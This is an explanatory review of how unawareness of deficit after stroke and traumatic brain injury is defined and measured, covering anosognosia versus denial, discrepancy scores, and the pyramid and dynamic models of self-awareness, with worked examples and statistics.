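# Graded and multidimensional models of awareness of deficit after brain injury

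## What unawareness of deficit is and how it is measured

Brain damage can take away an ability and some or all of the person's awareness that it is gone. Neurologists call this unawareness anosognosia. The classic case is a patient who denies being paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain. After a traumatic brain injury, for example from a car crash or a fall, clinicians more often speak of impaired self-awareness, meaning reduced awareness of one's cognitive, social or practical difficulties. Either condition may be complete or partial, and may clear within weeks or last for life. Both matter in rehabilitation because people who see no problem have little reason to work on it, and some go back to driving or managing their own money when they should not.

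The American neuropsychologist George Prigatano recalls a typical stroke case in *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment* (2024). A woman in her seventies had recently had a stroke and could not move her left side. When her neurologist asked whether she had difficulty moving her hands and arms, she replied "not that I know." He asked her to raise both hands. She raised the right one, seemed to ignore his question about the left, and showed no emotion.

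A hypothetical example is a man who ran a busy sales office before a crash injured his brain. He agrees that his memory is bad, but when asked about his plans, he says he will return next month to the same job and hours. He knows about the deficit but does not connect it with his work. Several models of awareness are attempts to describe this difference between knowing about a deficit and recognizing its consequences. The best known distinguishes knowing about a deficit, noticing a problem as it happens, and foreseeing a problem.

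### Anosognosia, impaired self-awareness and denial

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914. As *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* recounts, he applied it to two patients with right-hemisphere strokes and left hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis. The word "seemed" was prudent, since an examiner has to infer awareness from what patients say and do. Babinski used another word, anosodiaphoria, for patients who are merely indifferent to a deficit. Later writers extended the term anosognosia to blindness in half the visual field, language impairment and other losses.

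The term impaired self-awareness is much newer. In 1980 Prigatano opened a rehabilitation programme in which a few patients, most with severe head injuries, spent six hours a day, four days a week, for six to twelve months. They could generally perceive changes in sensation and movement, but they failed to mention or played down their cognitive and behavioural limits. He first called this "unrealistic appraisal of the self" and adopted the present name in 1991. He classifies it as the incomplete form of anosognosia, in which patients have lost only part of their awareness of a function.

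Patients in psychological denial can say the same things as patients with neurological unawareness. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, define denial of disability as an emotional reaction, often automatic, that serves to keep anxiety-provoking thoughts and feelings out of awareness. Prigatano's example is a 37-year-old woman with a severe head injury and dense amnesia, who smiled and said that her memory was fine and that her only difficulty was walking. When staff pressed her, she became anxious and angry and insisted that she was right. The woman with the paralysed arm had shown no feeling at all, and clinicians rely mostly on this contrast to tell the two conditions apart. Faced with evidence of a deficit, patients with neurological unawareness tend to look blank or puzzled, go on answering questions and accept treatment passively.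 Patients in denial argue, blame the test or make it unpleasant to keep asking.

The sales manager is harder to classify. Prigatano and Sherer list "yes, I have a memory problem but it does not really affect my work" among the markers of denial, because the speaker is playing down a problem he partly recognises. But a man who could not see why a manager needs a good memory might say the same thing. To tell the difference, his clinician would have to challenge the claim and observe his reaction.

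The evidence for distinguishing unawareness from denial is thin. In 1998 Prigatano and a colleague drew up a clinician's checklist with ten items for each. Terneusen and colleagues tried it on 78 Dutch patients, and Prigatano and Sherer report that ratings of unawareness rose with the length of the confused, amnesic period after the injury (a correlation of 0.37) while ratings of denial did not (0.08), as one would expect if only unawareness came directly from the damage. But Prigatano later wrote that Terneusen and colleagues' work could neither confirm nor disconfirm his proposals. People who get upset when they talk about their disabilities often refuse to join such studies, so the patients most likely to be in denial are often missing from the data. Clinicians still have to decide whether a patient is unaware or in denial, because the recommended treatments conflict. Prigatano and Sherer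 recommend gently giving an unaware patient tasks that reveal the limitation, but keeping these tasks from a patient in denial until the distress has eased.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they compare what patients report about themselves with a standard presumed to be more accurate. The methods differ mainly in the choice of standard.

The most common method is self-proxy discrepancy. Patients and someone who knows them both rate the patients' abilities, and the difference between the ratings is the discrepancy score. The two most widely used questionnaires are the Patient Competency Rating Scale and the Awareness Questionnaire, which has 17 items comparing patients' current abilities with their abilities before the injury. Some patients rate themselves as better than before the injury, and Prigatano and Sherer say these patients are essentially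 always severely unaware.

Performance discrepancy methods compare a patient's self-assessment with a test result instead of a relative's report. An examiner may compare a patient's opinion of his memory with his score on a memory test, or ask him to predict a result before he takes the test. In another version, an observer counts the mistakes a patient makes during a test of sustained attention or a household task with several steps, and records which ones the patient notices or tries to correct. Prigatano and Sherer treat this version as a separate method and caution that there is limited evidence on how such measures relate to the broader unawareness that affects rehabilitation.

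In a structured interview, the examiner asks set questions and scores the answers. The Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview, used for head injury, gives separate scores from 0 to 3 for awareness of impairments, awareness of their effects on daily life, and ability to set realistic goals. The sales manager would do well on the first and badly on the other two. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes the usual scale for paralysis, which also runs from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their complaints, 1 if they mention it only when asked about their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 if they never admit it. An aware patient can therefore score 1 if pain bothers him more than his paralysed arm does. An unaware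 patient who is interviewed repeatedly may learn the expected answers.

Interviews also require language, which strokes in the left hemisphere often impair. In *Anosognosia for Motor Impairment Following Left Brain Damage*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2009) therefore gave such patients a second instrument alongside a structured interview. Beccherle and colleagues report that 40 per cent of a sample of 33 showed signs of unawareness on a test in which patients judge drawings of everyday actions. Part of the old link between anosognosia and the right hemisphere may come from how examiners tested for it.

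The last method, clinician rating, relies on the judgement of professionals who have seen the patient in many situations. In Prigatano's early version, patients rated from 0 to 10 how aware they were of the injury's effects on them, and staff rated the patients' awareness on the same scale. Patients whose treatment succeeded said they were not totally aware, and the staff agreed. Those whose treatment failed insisted that they were totally aware, and the staff disagreed.

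### A discrepancy score worked through

On the Patient Competency Rating Scale (Prigatano, 1986, *Patient Competency Rating*), the patient answers thirty questions about how much of a problem he has with practical things such as dressing, handling money, remembering names, accepting criticism and controlling his temper. He rates each from 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"), so totals run from 30 to 150. A relative or clinician fills in a matching form about him.

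Suppose the sales manager gives himself 3 on the four memory questions and 5 on the other twenty-six. His total is 4 × 3 + 26 × 5 = 142. *The Patient Competency Rating Scale* (Kolakowsky-Hayner, 2010) reports an average of 144 for 28 uninjured Spanish adults, so his total is almost normal. His wife also gives him 3 on the memory questions, and 5 on fourteen others, such as cooking and laundry. On the remaining twelve, which concern work, planning, temper and getting on with people, she gives him 3. Her total is 12 + 70 + 36 = 118, and the discrepancy score is 142 − 118 = 24. This is above the cutoff for clinically significant unawareness in both early work with the scale (9 or 10 points) and more recent work (20 points).

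Kolakowsky-Hayner describes two methods besides subtracting the totals. In one, the examiner counts the items on which the patient's rating is higher, lower or the same, and classifies him by the largest count. The manager rates himself higher than his wife does on twelve items, lower on none and the same on eighteen, so this method classifies him as agreeing with her and having no problem of awareness. The other method compares the ratings item by item, which gives a gap of zero on memory and two points on each of the twelve disputed questions. This is the most informative of the three methods because it shows where the patient's awareness is impaired.

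The husband's score can change even if his own answers stay the same, because it also depends on his wife's ratings. If she thinks it disloyal to criticise him and gives him 4 on the twelve disputed questions, her total rises to 130 and his score falls to 12, well under the 20-point line. If she is worn out and marks the fourteen agreed items down from 5 to 4, her total falls to 104 and his score rises to 38.

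Relatives' ratings may depend on their culture, their distress and what they can observe. When Prigatano and colleagues used the scale in Japan, patients rated themselves higher than their therapists did, but relatives tended to agree with the patients. The researchers attributed this to a culture in which people rarely discuss someone's emotional and social failings openly. In another of Prigatano's studies, relatives' distress had a correlation of 0.52 with how unaware they judged the patient to be. Prigatano thinks the unawareness causes the distress, though distressed relatives may also give harsher ratings. In *Psychological Outcome in Young Survivors of Severe TBI*, young patients and their relatives agreed well about outwardly visible problems but only fairly or poorly about the rest. *Measuring Neurobehavioral Disabilities Among Severe Brain Injury Survivors* found that relatives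 and other informants reported fewer problems with aggression and communication than the survivors themselves did.

The scale's developers acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the other person's rating is the true one. The scale has good reliability, with relatives' ratings on two occasions correlating at 0.92, but consistently biased ratings could correlate just as highly.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict fails

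Classifying patients as aware or unaware requires a cutoff, and the share classed as unaware depends heavily on where it is set. In a Spanish sample that Prigatano and Sherer cite, 40 per cent of patients rated themselves at least 5 points above their relatives' ratings. In a later study, 20 per cent met a 20-point cutoff. The samples differed, and the Spanish one included mild injuries, but raising the cutoff from 5 to 20 points would reduce the share in any sample. The choice of instrument also matters, even in the same patients. Of 80 people with moderate or severe head injuries, 12 per cent fell into the worst category on the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview and 26 per cent on the Awareness Questionnaire.

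Commonly cited estimates vary even more widely. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, give 30–50 per cent for moderate to severe traumatic brain injury, but 76–97 per cent for patients in the early post-acute phase, typically the first year. The two ranges are compatible because the higher one includes anyone with at least some impairment of awareness, at a time when impairment is common. Figures for unawareness of paralysis after stroke vary just as much. Beccherle and colleagues give a range of 15 to 54.1 per cent depending on the method, and *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives 10–18 per cent for acute patients. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, cites a fall from 44 to 20 per cent as time since the injury increased.

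A single patient can also be hard to classify as aware or unaware. According to Beccherle and colleagues, people with anosognosia for hemiplegia may answer correctly about their paralysis and be unaware of it again moments later. Some admit that the hand is hard to move but claim in the same conversation that they manage daily life without trouble. Some are aware of paralysis in the leg but not the arm; the reverse is rarer. Others deny the paralysis in words yet behave as if they knew of it, which researchers call implicit awareness.

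Awareness also differs from one deficit to another. Prigatano's head-injured patients acknowledged physical changes far more readily than social ones. One young man with large bruises on both frontal lobes did very well on many neuropsychological tests and believed he had completely recovered. He kept talking to a physiotherapist who had turned her head away to end the conversation, and was perplexed when she became irritated. When Prigatano raised this with him afterwards, he answered, "you psychologists look for problems everywhere." Social mistakes are harder to notice than a leg that gives way because they often show only in another person's face, and the injury may have damaged the patient's ability to read faces.

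Stroke patients provide an especially clear test of whether people can be unaware of one deficit while aware of another, because many people with right-hemisphere strokes have both a weak or paralysed left side and neglect, a failure to attend to things on the left. *Unawareness of deficits after right hemisphere stroke* (Jehkonen, Ahonen and colleagues, 2000) examined 57 consecutive patients ten days, three months and a year after the stroke. By Gainotti's account of the results, 10 patients were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness, and 2 were aware of their neglect but not their weakness. This is a double dissociation, in which each kind of awareness can fail without the other, and Jehkonen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of unawareness are independent impairments.

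Still, the evidence for the rarer half of that pattern comes from two people. In the other studies Gainotti found that measured both kinds of awareness in the same patients, patients also tended to be unaware of their neglect more often than of their weakness. In one of them, 29 per cent of right-hemisphere patients were unaware of their weakness, while half of those tested for awareness of their neglect were unaware of it. Jehkonen and colleagues' unaware patients also had poorer orientation and verbal memory than the aware ones, so some of their unawareness was more general than the word "independent" implies. But single cases also support the rarer half of the pattern. Prigatano and colleagues described a patient who, after a brain haemorrhage, was aware of being completely blind but not of being paralysed.

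## The pyramid model: intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness

A patient can be partly aware of a single deficit, as the sales manager is of his memory loss. In *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989) divided awareness deficits into intellectual, emergent and anticipatory ones. They pictured the three kinds of awareness as a pyramid with intellectual awareness at the base, and argued that the type of awareness deficit determines which strategies a patient can use to work around a problem.

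### What each level requires

Intellectual awareness is knowledge that a function is impaired. In the doctoral thesis *Impaired self-awareness following acquired brain injury*, Murphy (2005) explains that it comes in degrees. A patient with a little awareness can say that his memory is poor, while one with more understands the consequences, for instance that he cannot count on remembering what a customer told him on the telephone. Crosson and colleagues thought that people with severe impairments of memory or abstract reasoning might never reach the fuller form.

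Emergent awareness is noticing a problem while it is happening. Besides knowing about the deficit, the patient has to keep track of what he is doing and recognise that it is going wrong. A man without emergent awareness can tell his doctor that he forgets things and then, ten minutes later, repeat a story to her without noticing.

Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing that a deficit will cause a problem. Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*, list three parts: expecting a problem because of the deficit, realising before acting which problem it will cause, and realising beforehand that a strategy would make the problem less likely. The first two are hard to tell apart. The third also requires the patient to know what helps, as well as what is wrong.

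In the pyramid model, emergent awareness also requires intellectual awareness, and anticipatory awareness requires both. The reasoning for the first step is probably that a man who misses an appointment must know his memory is impaired to recognize the lapse as a symptom. Otherwise he will attribute it to something else, such as a receptionist's mistake. To anticipate problems, he must also know about the impairment, and he presumably learns which situations to worry about by noticing his memory fail in some of them.

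Neither step always holds. Someone can notice that he has lost track of a conversation without having a settled belief about his memory, and he may form that belief through such moments. A therapist can also tell a patient which situations will be difficult, even if the patient has never noticed himself failing in them. Murphy describes interviews that Dirette published in 2002 with three patients who had completed a course of cognitive rehabilitation. They said that insight came slowly, with occasional "aha" moments when they compared how they now did a familiar task with how they used to do it. By their account, noticing came before knowledge. Their therapists instead credited the feedback they had given after tests. As Murphy points out, all three patients had memory impairments and may have forgotten the feedback.

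Tests of the model need to account for two more of its features. The model applies to one area of functioning at a time, so a patient may have anticipatory awareness of a weak leg but only emergent awareness of a poor memory. Crosson and colleagues treated psychological denial as an additional barrier, which can keep patients from acquiring intellectual awareness and reduce their motivation to use strategies.

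### Four kinds of compensation on one shopping trip

A compensation is a strategy for working around a deficit, such as checking a diary because one forgets appointments. Crosson and colleagues sorted compensations by what triggers them. A patient uses an anticipatory compensation when he expects a problem and a recognition compensation when he notices one. A situational compensation is a habit he follows every time a certain type of situation arises, whether or not he needs it. An external compensation starts with a prompt from someone else or a change to the patient's surroundings.

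Anticipatory compensation needs anticipatory awareness, and recognition compensation needs emergent awareness. Situational compensation needs only intellectual awareness, since the patient only has to know enough about the deficit to accept a compensatory rule and follow it. External compensation needs no awareness from the patient.

Suppose the sales manager goes to the supermarket for nine ingredients at different stages of his recovery. In the early weeks he is unaware of his memory loss. He sets off without a list, comes home with four things and says his wife never mentioned the others. Only external compensation will help him, so she gives him a list and rings him before he reaches the checkout.

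Later he has intellectual awareness. He will say that his memory is poor if someone asks, but he does not think of it as he puts on his coat, and he walks past the rice without realizing he has forgotten anything. A therapist can teach him never to enter a shop without a written list. He follows this rule whether he is buying nine ingredients or a single pint of milk, because he cannot judge when he needs a list.

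With emergent awareness, he may still leave without a list, but in the third aisle he realises that he has lost track of what he came for and rings home. This works if someone answers, but he has to get into difficulty first. With anticipatory awareness, he realises before leaving that he won't remember nine items and writes them down, though he doesn't bother when he only needs milk.

The patient brings the rice home in all four cases, so a clinician who looks only at the shopping cannot tell which level the patient has reached. Bergquist and Malec (2002) describe a patient who presented this difficulty to his therapists. Joe, a 50-year-old occupational therapist, had lost large parts of his frontal cortex in an operation to remove malformed blood vessels. For six months in a rehabilitation programme, he accepted what the staff told him about his memory and used his strategies reliably in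 real-life settings. When the daily treatment ended, he dropped the strategies and his functioning quickly declined. He explained that he had worked hard to please the therapists and avoid conflict, and that he had never felt as impaired as they said. In the pyramid model's terms, much of the compensation that looked self-directed had been external.

Murphy sees a problem for the model in a 1998 study by Sohlberg and colleagues, who trained two people with brain injuries to use strategies in daily life. Between them, they learned to interrupt less and to shop for groceries more independently, but their awareness did not increase. Murphy's objection assumes that using a strategy depends on anticipatory awareness. The fourfold division does not require this, since a trained routine can rely on other people's prompts. A patient who kept up a routine alone for years while believing that nothing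 was wrong with him would be stronger evidence against the model.

### Three kinds of awareness, and an order among them

In the pyramid model, intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness are distinct and build on each other in a fixed order. The first claim can be true without the second, and Toglia and Kirk's 2000 model keeps the three notions but drops the order.

If each of the three levels is either present or absent, there are eight possible profiles. A strict order, in which each level requires the one below it, allows four of them.

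| Intellectual | Emergent | Anticipatory | Allowed? | The man with memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | Sees no problem before or during the trip |
| yes | no | no | yes | Says his memory is poor, but neither foresees nor notices a lapse |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Notices in the shop that he has lost track |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Writes a list when he expects to need one |
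| no | yes | no | no | Notices that he has lost track, but maintains that his memory is fine |
| yes | no | yes | no | Writes a list because he expects to forget, but does not notice when he does |
| no | yes | yes | no | Expects and notices lapses, but denies having a memory problem |
| no | no | yes | no | Expects trouble on the trip, but denies having a memory problem and notices no lapses |

The last two profiles are close to incoherent, because the man would expect trouble from a deficit he denies having. The other two forbidden profiles are easy to imagine. A man with severe amnesia might notice each lapse as it happens but have forgotten them all by the evening, when someone asks him about his memory. Another might warn visitors that he repeats himself, because his wife has told him so often, and then repeat himself without noticing.

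Patients with forbidden profiles would count against the order, provided researchers measured each level separately, for the same deficit and at about the same time. A few such patients would not be enough, because measurement is imperfect. If the test for each kind of awareness gives the wrong answer one time in ten, 18 per cent of patients who have all three kinds will appear by chance to have a forbidden profile.

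Finding that most patients have allowed profiles would not establish the order either. If the three kinds of awareness were completely independent, and 80 per cent of patients had the intellectual kind, 50 per cent the emergent and 30 per cent the anticipatory, 75 per cent would still have one of the four allowed profiles. Similarly, the fact that patients do worst on anticipatory awareness is weak evidence for the order. Fewer people can juggle than swim, for example, but nobody has to learn to swim before learning to juggle. To test the order, researchers have to compare the number of forbidden profiles with the numbers that independence and measurement error would each produce.

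They also have to decide how much intellectual awareness is enough. If the sales manager notices his lapses in the shop, he fits the order under a lenient criterion, which requires only that he admit to a poor memory, but violates it under a strict one, which also requires that he see the consequences.

### The first attempt to test the order

In 2005, Murphy knew of only one published attempt to test whether awareness is hierarchical. That study, *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury* (Abreu, Seale and colleagues, 2001), included 55 people with acquired brain injury at a residential rehabilitation centre, all with the potential to live independently in the community again. Ten people without brain injury provided comparison data. Participants rated themselves on dressing, meal planning and money management, and clinicians rated their actual performance.

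According to Murphy, Abreu and colleagues used a different question to measure each level of awareness. For intellectual awareness, they asked participants before a task to predict how well they would do. For emergent awareness, they asked participants afterwards how well they had done. For anticipatory awareness, they asked how participants' performance might affect their ability to live independently, work and have fun.

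The patients rated their own performance higher than the clinicians did, and the differences were statistically significant at all three levels of awareness on all three tasks. Abreu and colleagues found no statistical support for a hierarchy among the levels. They limited this conclusion to the levels "as defined and measured in the present study" and called for new ways of defining the three kinds of awareness in practice.

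The caveat is well founded. Murphy argues that a prediction made just before a task measures anticipatory awareness, and that the question about living independently, working and having fun is too vague to do so. By Crosson and colleagues' definitions, that question seems closer to the fuller form of intellectual awareness, which includes understanding the implications of a deficit. The labels on the first and third questions may therefore be nearly reversed. The question about emergent awareness comes too late, because a patient may notice a mistake as he makes it but forget it before the examiner asks.

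The tasks were also a poor choice. The dressing task was to put on a sweatshirt, which most people fit enough to live independently could do, so they had few deficits to be unaware of. It is also hard to say how the ability to put on a sweatshirt might affect the ability to work. For meal planning, participants wrote out balanced menus for two days, and Murphy doubts that anyone could score these objectively. The study shows that the patients overestimated themselves, but with these questions, failing to find the order is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

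### A scale for all three levels

*The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* (Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scale of the same name, a more recent attempt to measure the levels separately. A therapist fills it in after observing the patient for up to ten sessions and hearing from the physiotherapist and a relative. The therapist scores 0 if the patient recognises a difficulty spontaneously, 1 if only after a cue, and 2 if not even then. Scores cover four areas: movement, cognition, emotion and behaviour, and other problems such as voice or swallowing. If the patient has no difficulty in an area, the therapist marks it as not applicable.

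The scale has eight items. Two measure declarative awareness, Bivona and colleagues' name for the intellectual level, by whether the patient recognises his difficulties and their implications. One measures emergent awareness. The other five measure anticipatory awareness by whether the patient sees that a task will be difficult for him, sets realistic goals, can name strategies, uses them effectively and carries them over to other settings.

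Reports from other people help show what a patient does in daily life. Bivona and colleagues argue that clinicians need this information because a patient who talks sensibly in an interview about future difficulties has shown only declarative awareness. The sales manager might tell a therapist that he ought to take a list and then leave home without one. But behaviour can also suggest awareness that a patient lacks. Joe would probably have scored well on using strategies during his six months of treatment, although he did not think he needed them.

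Bivona and colleagues tried the scale on 25 patients with severe brain injuries at a hospital in Rome, on average about four months after the injury. A neuropsychologist with some thirty years' experience also judged each patient's awareness at each level, without knowing the therapists' scores. The patients also completed the Patient Competency Rating Scale and the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview. Total scores on the new scale accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the neuropsychologist's overall judgement. Adding the discrepancy score from the Patient Competency Rating Scale improved the prediction of her overall and declarative judgements, but not of her emergent and anticipatory ones. Adding the interview did not improve the prediction of any of her judgements.

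Bivona and colleagues conclude that the scale can specifically assess emergent and anticipatory awareness. The correlations for the separate levels only partly support this. The declarative items correlated with the neuropsychologist's declarative judgement at 0.67, and the anticipatory items with her anticipatory judgement at 0.62, but the correlation for emergent awareness was only 0.33. Bivona and colleagues call this a tendency towards significance (p = 0.053) and attribute it to the small sample. That p-value corresponds to a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.11.

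The total score correlated at 0.74 with the neuropsychologist's judgement of emergent awareness, much more strongly than the emergent item did. If the emergent item measured something distinct, it should have done at least as well as a total in which anticipatory items outnumber it five to one. A single item may not measure a level of awareness reliably, or the neuropsychologist's judgements may largely reflect a general impression of how aware each patient was.

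Bivona and colleagues also found that the three sets of items correlated strongly with one another. This could mean that the levels depend on each other, as the pyramid implies, but it could equally mean that patients vary along a single dimension of awareness, or that a therapist who thinks a patient is unaware rates him as unaware on every item. Bivona and colleagues did not examine whether two therapists would give the same patient the same scores, and they call their findings preliminary. They also analysed total and subscale scores and did not count how many patients showed each pattern of scores across the three levels, so their results do not test the order of the levels.

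### Why clinicians still use the pyramid

The pyramid is still in everyday use, despite weak evidence for the order of its levels. CHSS eLearning's online training page *Insight and awareness* teaches it by name. Psychiatric Times (2026) explains it to clinicians but describes the three levels as "independent", which contradicts the pyramid's implication that each level depends on the one below. *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test* examines a test named after the top level.

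Murphy finds the model appealing partly because it is concrete. It involves no speculation about brain mechanisms, and it gives clinicians a way to classify patients and researchers a common vocabulary for comparing studies. It also helps clinicians choose a treatment based on what they observe. Sigala and colleagues suggest that feedback during a task may help patients who know about their deficit but do not notice it in action, while patients with little awareness of any kind need work on their knowledge of the deficit. For patients who cannot gain that knowledge, the model supports external compensations, such as training the family and labelling cupboards.

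Bergquist and Malec report Crosson and colleagues' stronger argument that treatment is likely to fail unless clinicians assess awareness accurately, because a patient's level of awareness determines how far his gains carry over to other settings. Joe's relapse fits this argument, though a single case cannot show how often such failures happen. For patients who can go further, *Informational Practices of Postacute Brain Injury Patients During Personal Recovery* describes emergent and anticipatory awareness as the primary focus of rehabilitation, since they allow patients to start compensating on their own.

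Most of these uses need only the distinction between kinds of awareness. A therapist can choose live feedback for a man who does not notice his memory lapses, whether or not emergent awareness depends on intellectual awareness. The order of the levels matters when she decides what to work on first. If she follows it strictly, she will wait until he acknowledges his memory loss before practising with him in a supermarket. But that practice may be how he learns of the loss, if Dirette's patients were right about how they gained insight.

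## The dynamic model: what patients know beforehand and what they notice during a task

The pyramid model cannot explain a man who notices himself losing track of a conversation but maintains that his memory is fine. Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy does not capture the complexities of patients' symptoms, and proposed an alternative that later writers call the Dynamic Comprehensive Model of Awareness. In this model, patients' knowledge before a task and their awareness during it influence each other, and neither has to come first.

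### How knowledge and online awareness affect each other

Metacognitive knowledge consists of the beliefs a patient holds before a task begins. In a summary for occupational therapists, Cho divides it into what patients understand about their own abilities and limits, and what they know about tasks, strategies and mental processes in general. The sales manager's belief that he forgets names is about his own limits, while his belief that he remembers them better when he repeats them aloud is about strategies.

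Online awareness concerns a particular task. The patient estimates how hard it will be, monitors himself while doing it and judges the result afterwards. Toglia and Goverover (2022), in *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness*, suggest that these judgements call on different skills. They review 54 studies that use the model, but Toglia helped to create it, so their assessment is not independent.

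Suppose the sales manager returns for a trial week and chairs a kind of meeting he has chaired hundreds of times. He believes that his memory is poor but that he runs meetings as well as ever, so he expects no trouble and takes no notes. Twenty minutes in, a colleague gives him a puzzled look, and he realises that he has asked the same question twice. Surprised, he starts taking notes. His beliefs set his expectations, which determined how he started the meeting and what surprised him.

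Experience during tasks also changes a patient's beliefs about his abilities, but more slowly. He can put one lapse down to tiredness. If he repeats himself in meeting after meeting, the mismatch between what he expected and what happened should eventually change his beliefs about his ability to chair them, and he will bring notes to the next one. Toglia and Goverover describe metacognitive knowledge as relatively stable, changing only through repeated successes and difficulties, while online awareness varies with the task, the patient's mood and how much the activity matters to him. They add that patients who cannot update their knowledge use strategies less effectively and may lose their sense of control. For this part of the model, Toglia and Kirk drew on research into self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can do what he sets out to do.

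### What the model keeps from the pyramid and what it drops

The dynamic model keeps all three kinds of awareness. According to Sigala and colleagues, metacognitive knowledge broadly corresponds to intellectual awareness, recognising errors as they occur to emergent awareness, and appraising the demands of a task to anticipatory awareness. The model no longer requires each kind to rest on the one below, so a patient can notice errors without first knowing about his deficit, or know about it without noticing any errors.

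The dynamic model also redefines the categories of awareness. Metacognitive knowledge is broader than intellectual awareness because it includes beliefs about tasks and strategies as well as about the deficit. Online awareness combines emergent and anticipatory awareness, which were separate levels of the pyramid, with the patient's judgement after the task. Crosson and colleagues already allowed awareness to differ between deficits, such as a weak leg and a poor memory, and Toglia and Kirk also allow it to differ between two tasks that depend on the same poor memory.

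This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. The pyramid rules out four of the eight possible combinations of the three kinds of awareness, but the dynamic model rules out none, so no single patient could disprove it. It still has testable implications. Online awareness should vary more from task to task than metacognitive knowledge does, and should change sooner with experience. The two should be distinguishable, rather than both reflecting a single overall level of awareness. They should also be at least somewhat related, because each affects the other.

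### Familiarity, difficulty and setting

Toglia and Kirk say that familiar tasks help awareness because they give the patient a basis for judging how he is doing now. The sales manager knows how his meetings used to go, but he has no idea what a good score on an unfamiliar computer puzzle would be, so a bad one may not suggest to him that anything is wrong. Toglia and Kirk also advise therapists to simplify familiar tasks until they match what the patient can process, probably because a task that takes all his attention leaves none for checking his work.

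The setting matters partly because it determines how much feedback the manager gets. In a meeting, he can tell from colleagues' faces and answers that something has gone wrong. If he forgets to ring a customer back, he doesn't find out until the customer complains.

Toglia and Goverover cite several studies in which online awareness changed with the task. Rotenberg-Shpigelman and colleagues found that both anticipatory and emergent awareness were significantly worse on complex everyday activities, such as shopping and handling money, than on basic ones, such as washing and dressing. Quiles and colleagues found that online awareness differed between memory tasks and tests of social understanding. Doig and colleagues watched people with head injuries do activities that mattered to them, including cooking and budgeting, and found that the frequency and type of their errors, and their ability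 to correct them, could vary with the activity. Chudoba and Schmitter-Edgecombe found that people with mild cognitive impairment revised their view of their performance normally after everyday tasks but not after memory tests.

These findings fit the model, but patients also have more room to misjudge themselves on harder tasks. A man who never makes a mistake in dressing cannot overlook one or overrate himself by much. If he believes he dresses and pays bills equally well, but he actually pays bills poorly, his awareness will look worse for bills even though he holds the same belief about both.

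Metacognitive knowledge varies too, mainly between areas of functioning. Goverover and colleagues found that people with multiple sclerosis were less aware of their difficulties with problem-solving and practical tasks than of those in social interaction, but Prigatano found that social failings were among the last things his patients with head injuries acknowledged. Multiple sclerosis and head injury damage the brain differently, so there may be no general ranking of which deficits are hardest for patients to recognize.

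### Three kinds of awareness in the same 31 patients

To find out whether metacognitive knowledge and online awareness are distinct, researchers have to measure both in the same people. O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues did this in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury* (2007), with 31 patients and 31 uninjured controls. They assessed metacognitive knowledge with an interview about the patient's difficulties and with discrepancy scores on three questionnaires: the Patient Competency Rating Scale, one on everyday slips of memory and attention, and one on behaviour that often changes after frontal lobe damage.

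To measure emergent awareness, they gave participants a sustained-attention task and asked them to say "hit" whenever they noticed they had made an error. These tasks are deliberately monotonous. Typically, digits appear one after another and the person presses a button for every digit except one, which appears occasionally. Someone whose mind has wandered presses for that digit too, and may not realise it.

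To measure anticipatory awareness, O'Keeffe and colleagues asked participants to predict their own scores on two short tests. Digit span is the longest string of digits a person can repeat, and word fluency is the number of words they can produce in a fixed time under a rule, such as beginning with a given letter. Predictions closer to the actual scores indicated better awareness.

Emergent and anticipatory awareness correlated at 0.717, so patients who caught more of their errors also tended to predict their scores better. Metacognitive knowledge correlated at only 0.184 with emergent awareness and 0.009 with anticipatory awareness. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 51 per cent for emergent and anticipatory awareness, 3 per cent for knowledge and emergent awareness, and almost nothing for knowledge and anticipatory awareness.

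With 31 patients, all three figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval around *r* = 0.184 runs from −0.18 to 0.51. The standard method is to convert *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), which is 0.186 here, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors of 1/√(*n* − 3) = 0.189, and convert the results back to correlations.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
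| Emergent and anticipatory awareness | 0.717 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Metacognitive knowledge and emergent awareness | 0.184 | −0.18 to 0.51 |
| Metacognitive knowledge and anticipatory awareness | 0.009 | −0.35 to 0.36 |

The results are compatible with a correlation of up to 0.51 between knowledge and error-noticing, and up to 0.36 between knowledge and prediction, so they do not show that knowledge and online awareness are unrelated. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 31 people would get a statistically significant result only about 37 per cent of the time.

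Measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is, which widens the range of possible true correlations. If the measure of knowledge had a reliability of 0.8 and the online measures had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.35, which lies inside both of the lower intervals.

It is better established that the two online measures correlated more strongly with each other than either did with metacognitive knowledge. Williams's test, which compares correlations from the same sample, gives *t* values of 2.7 and 4.1 with 28 degrees of freedom, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

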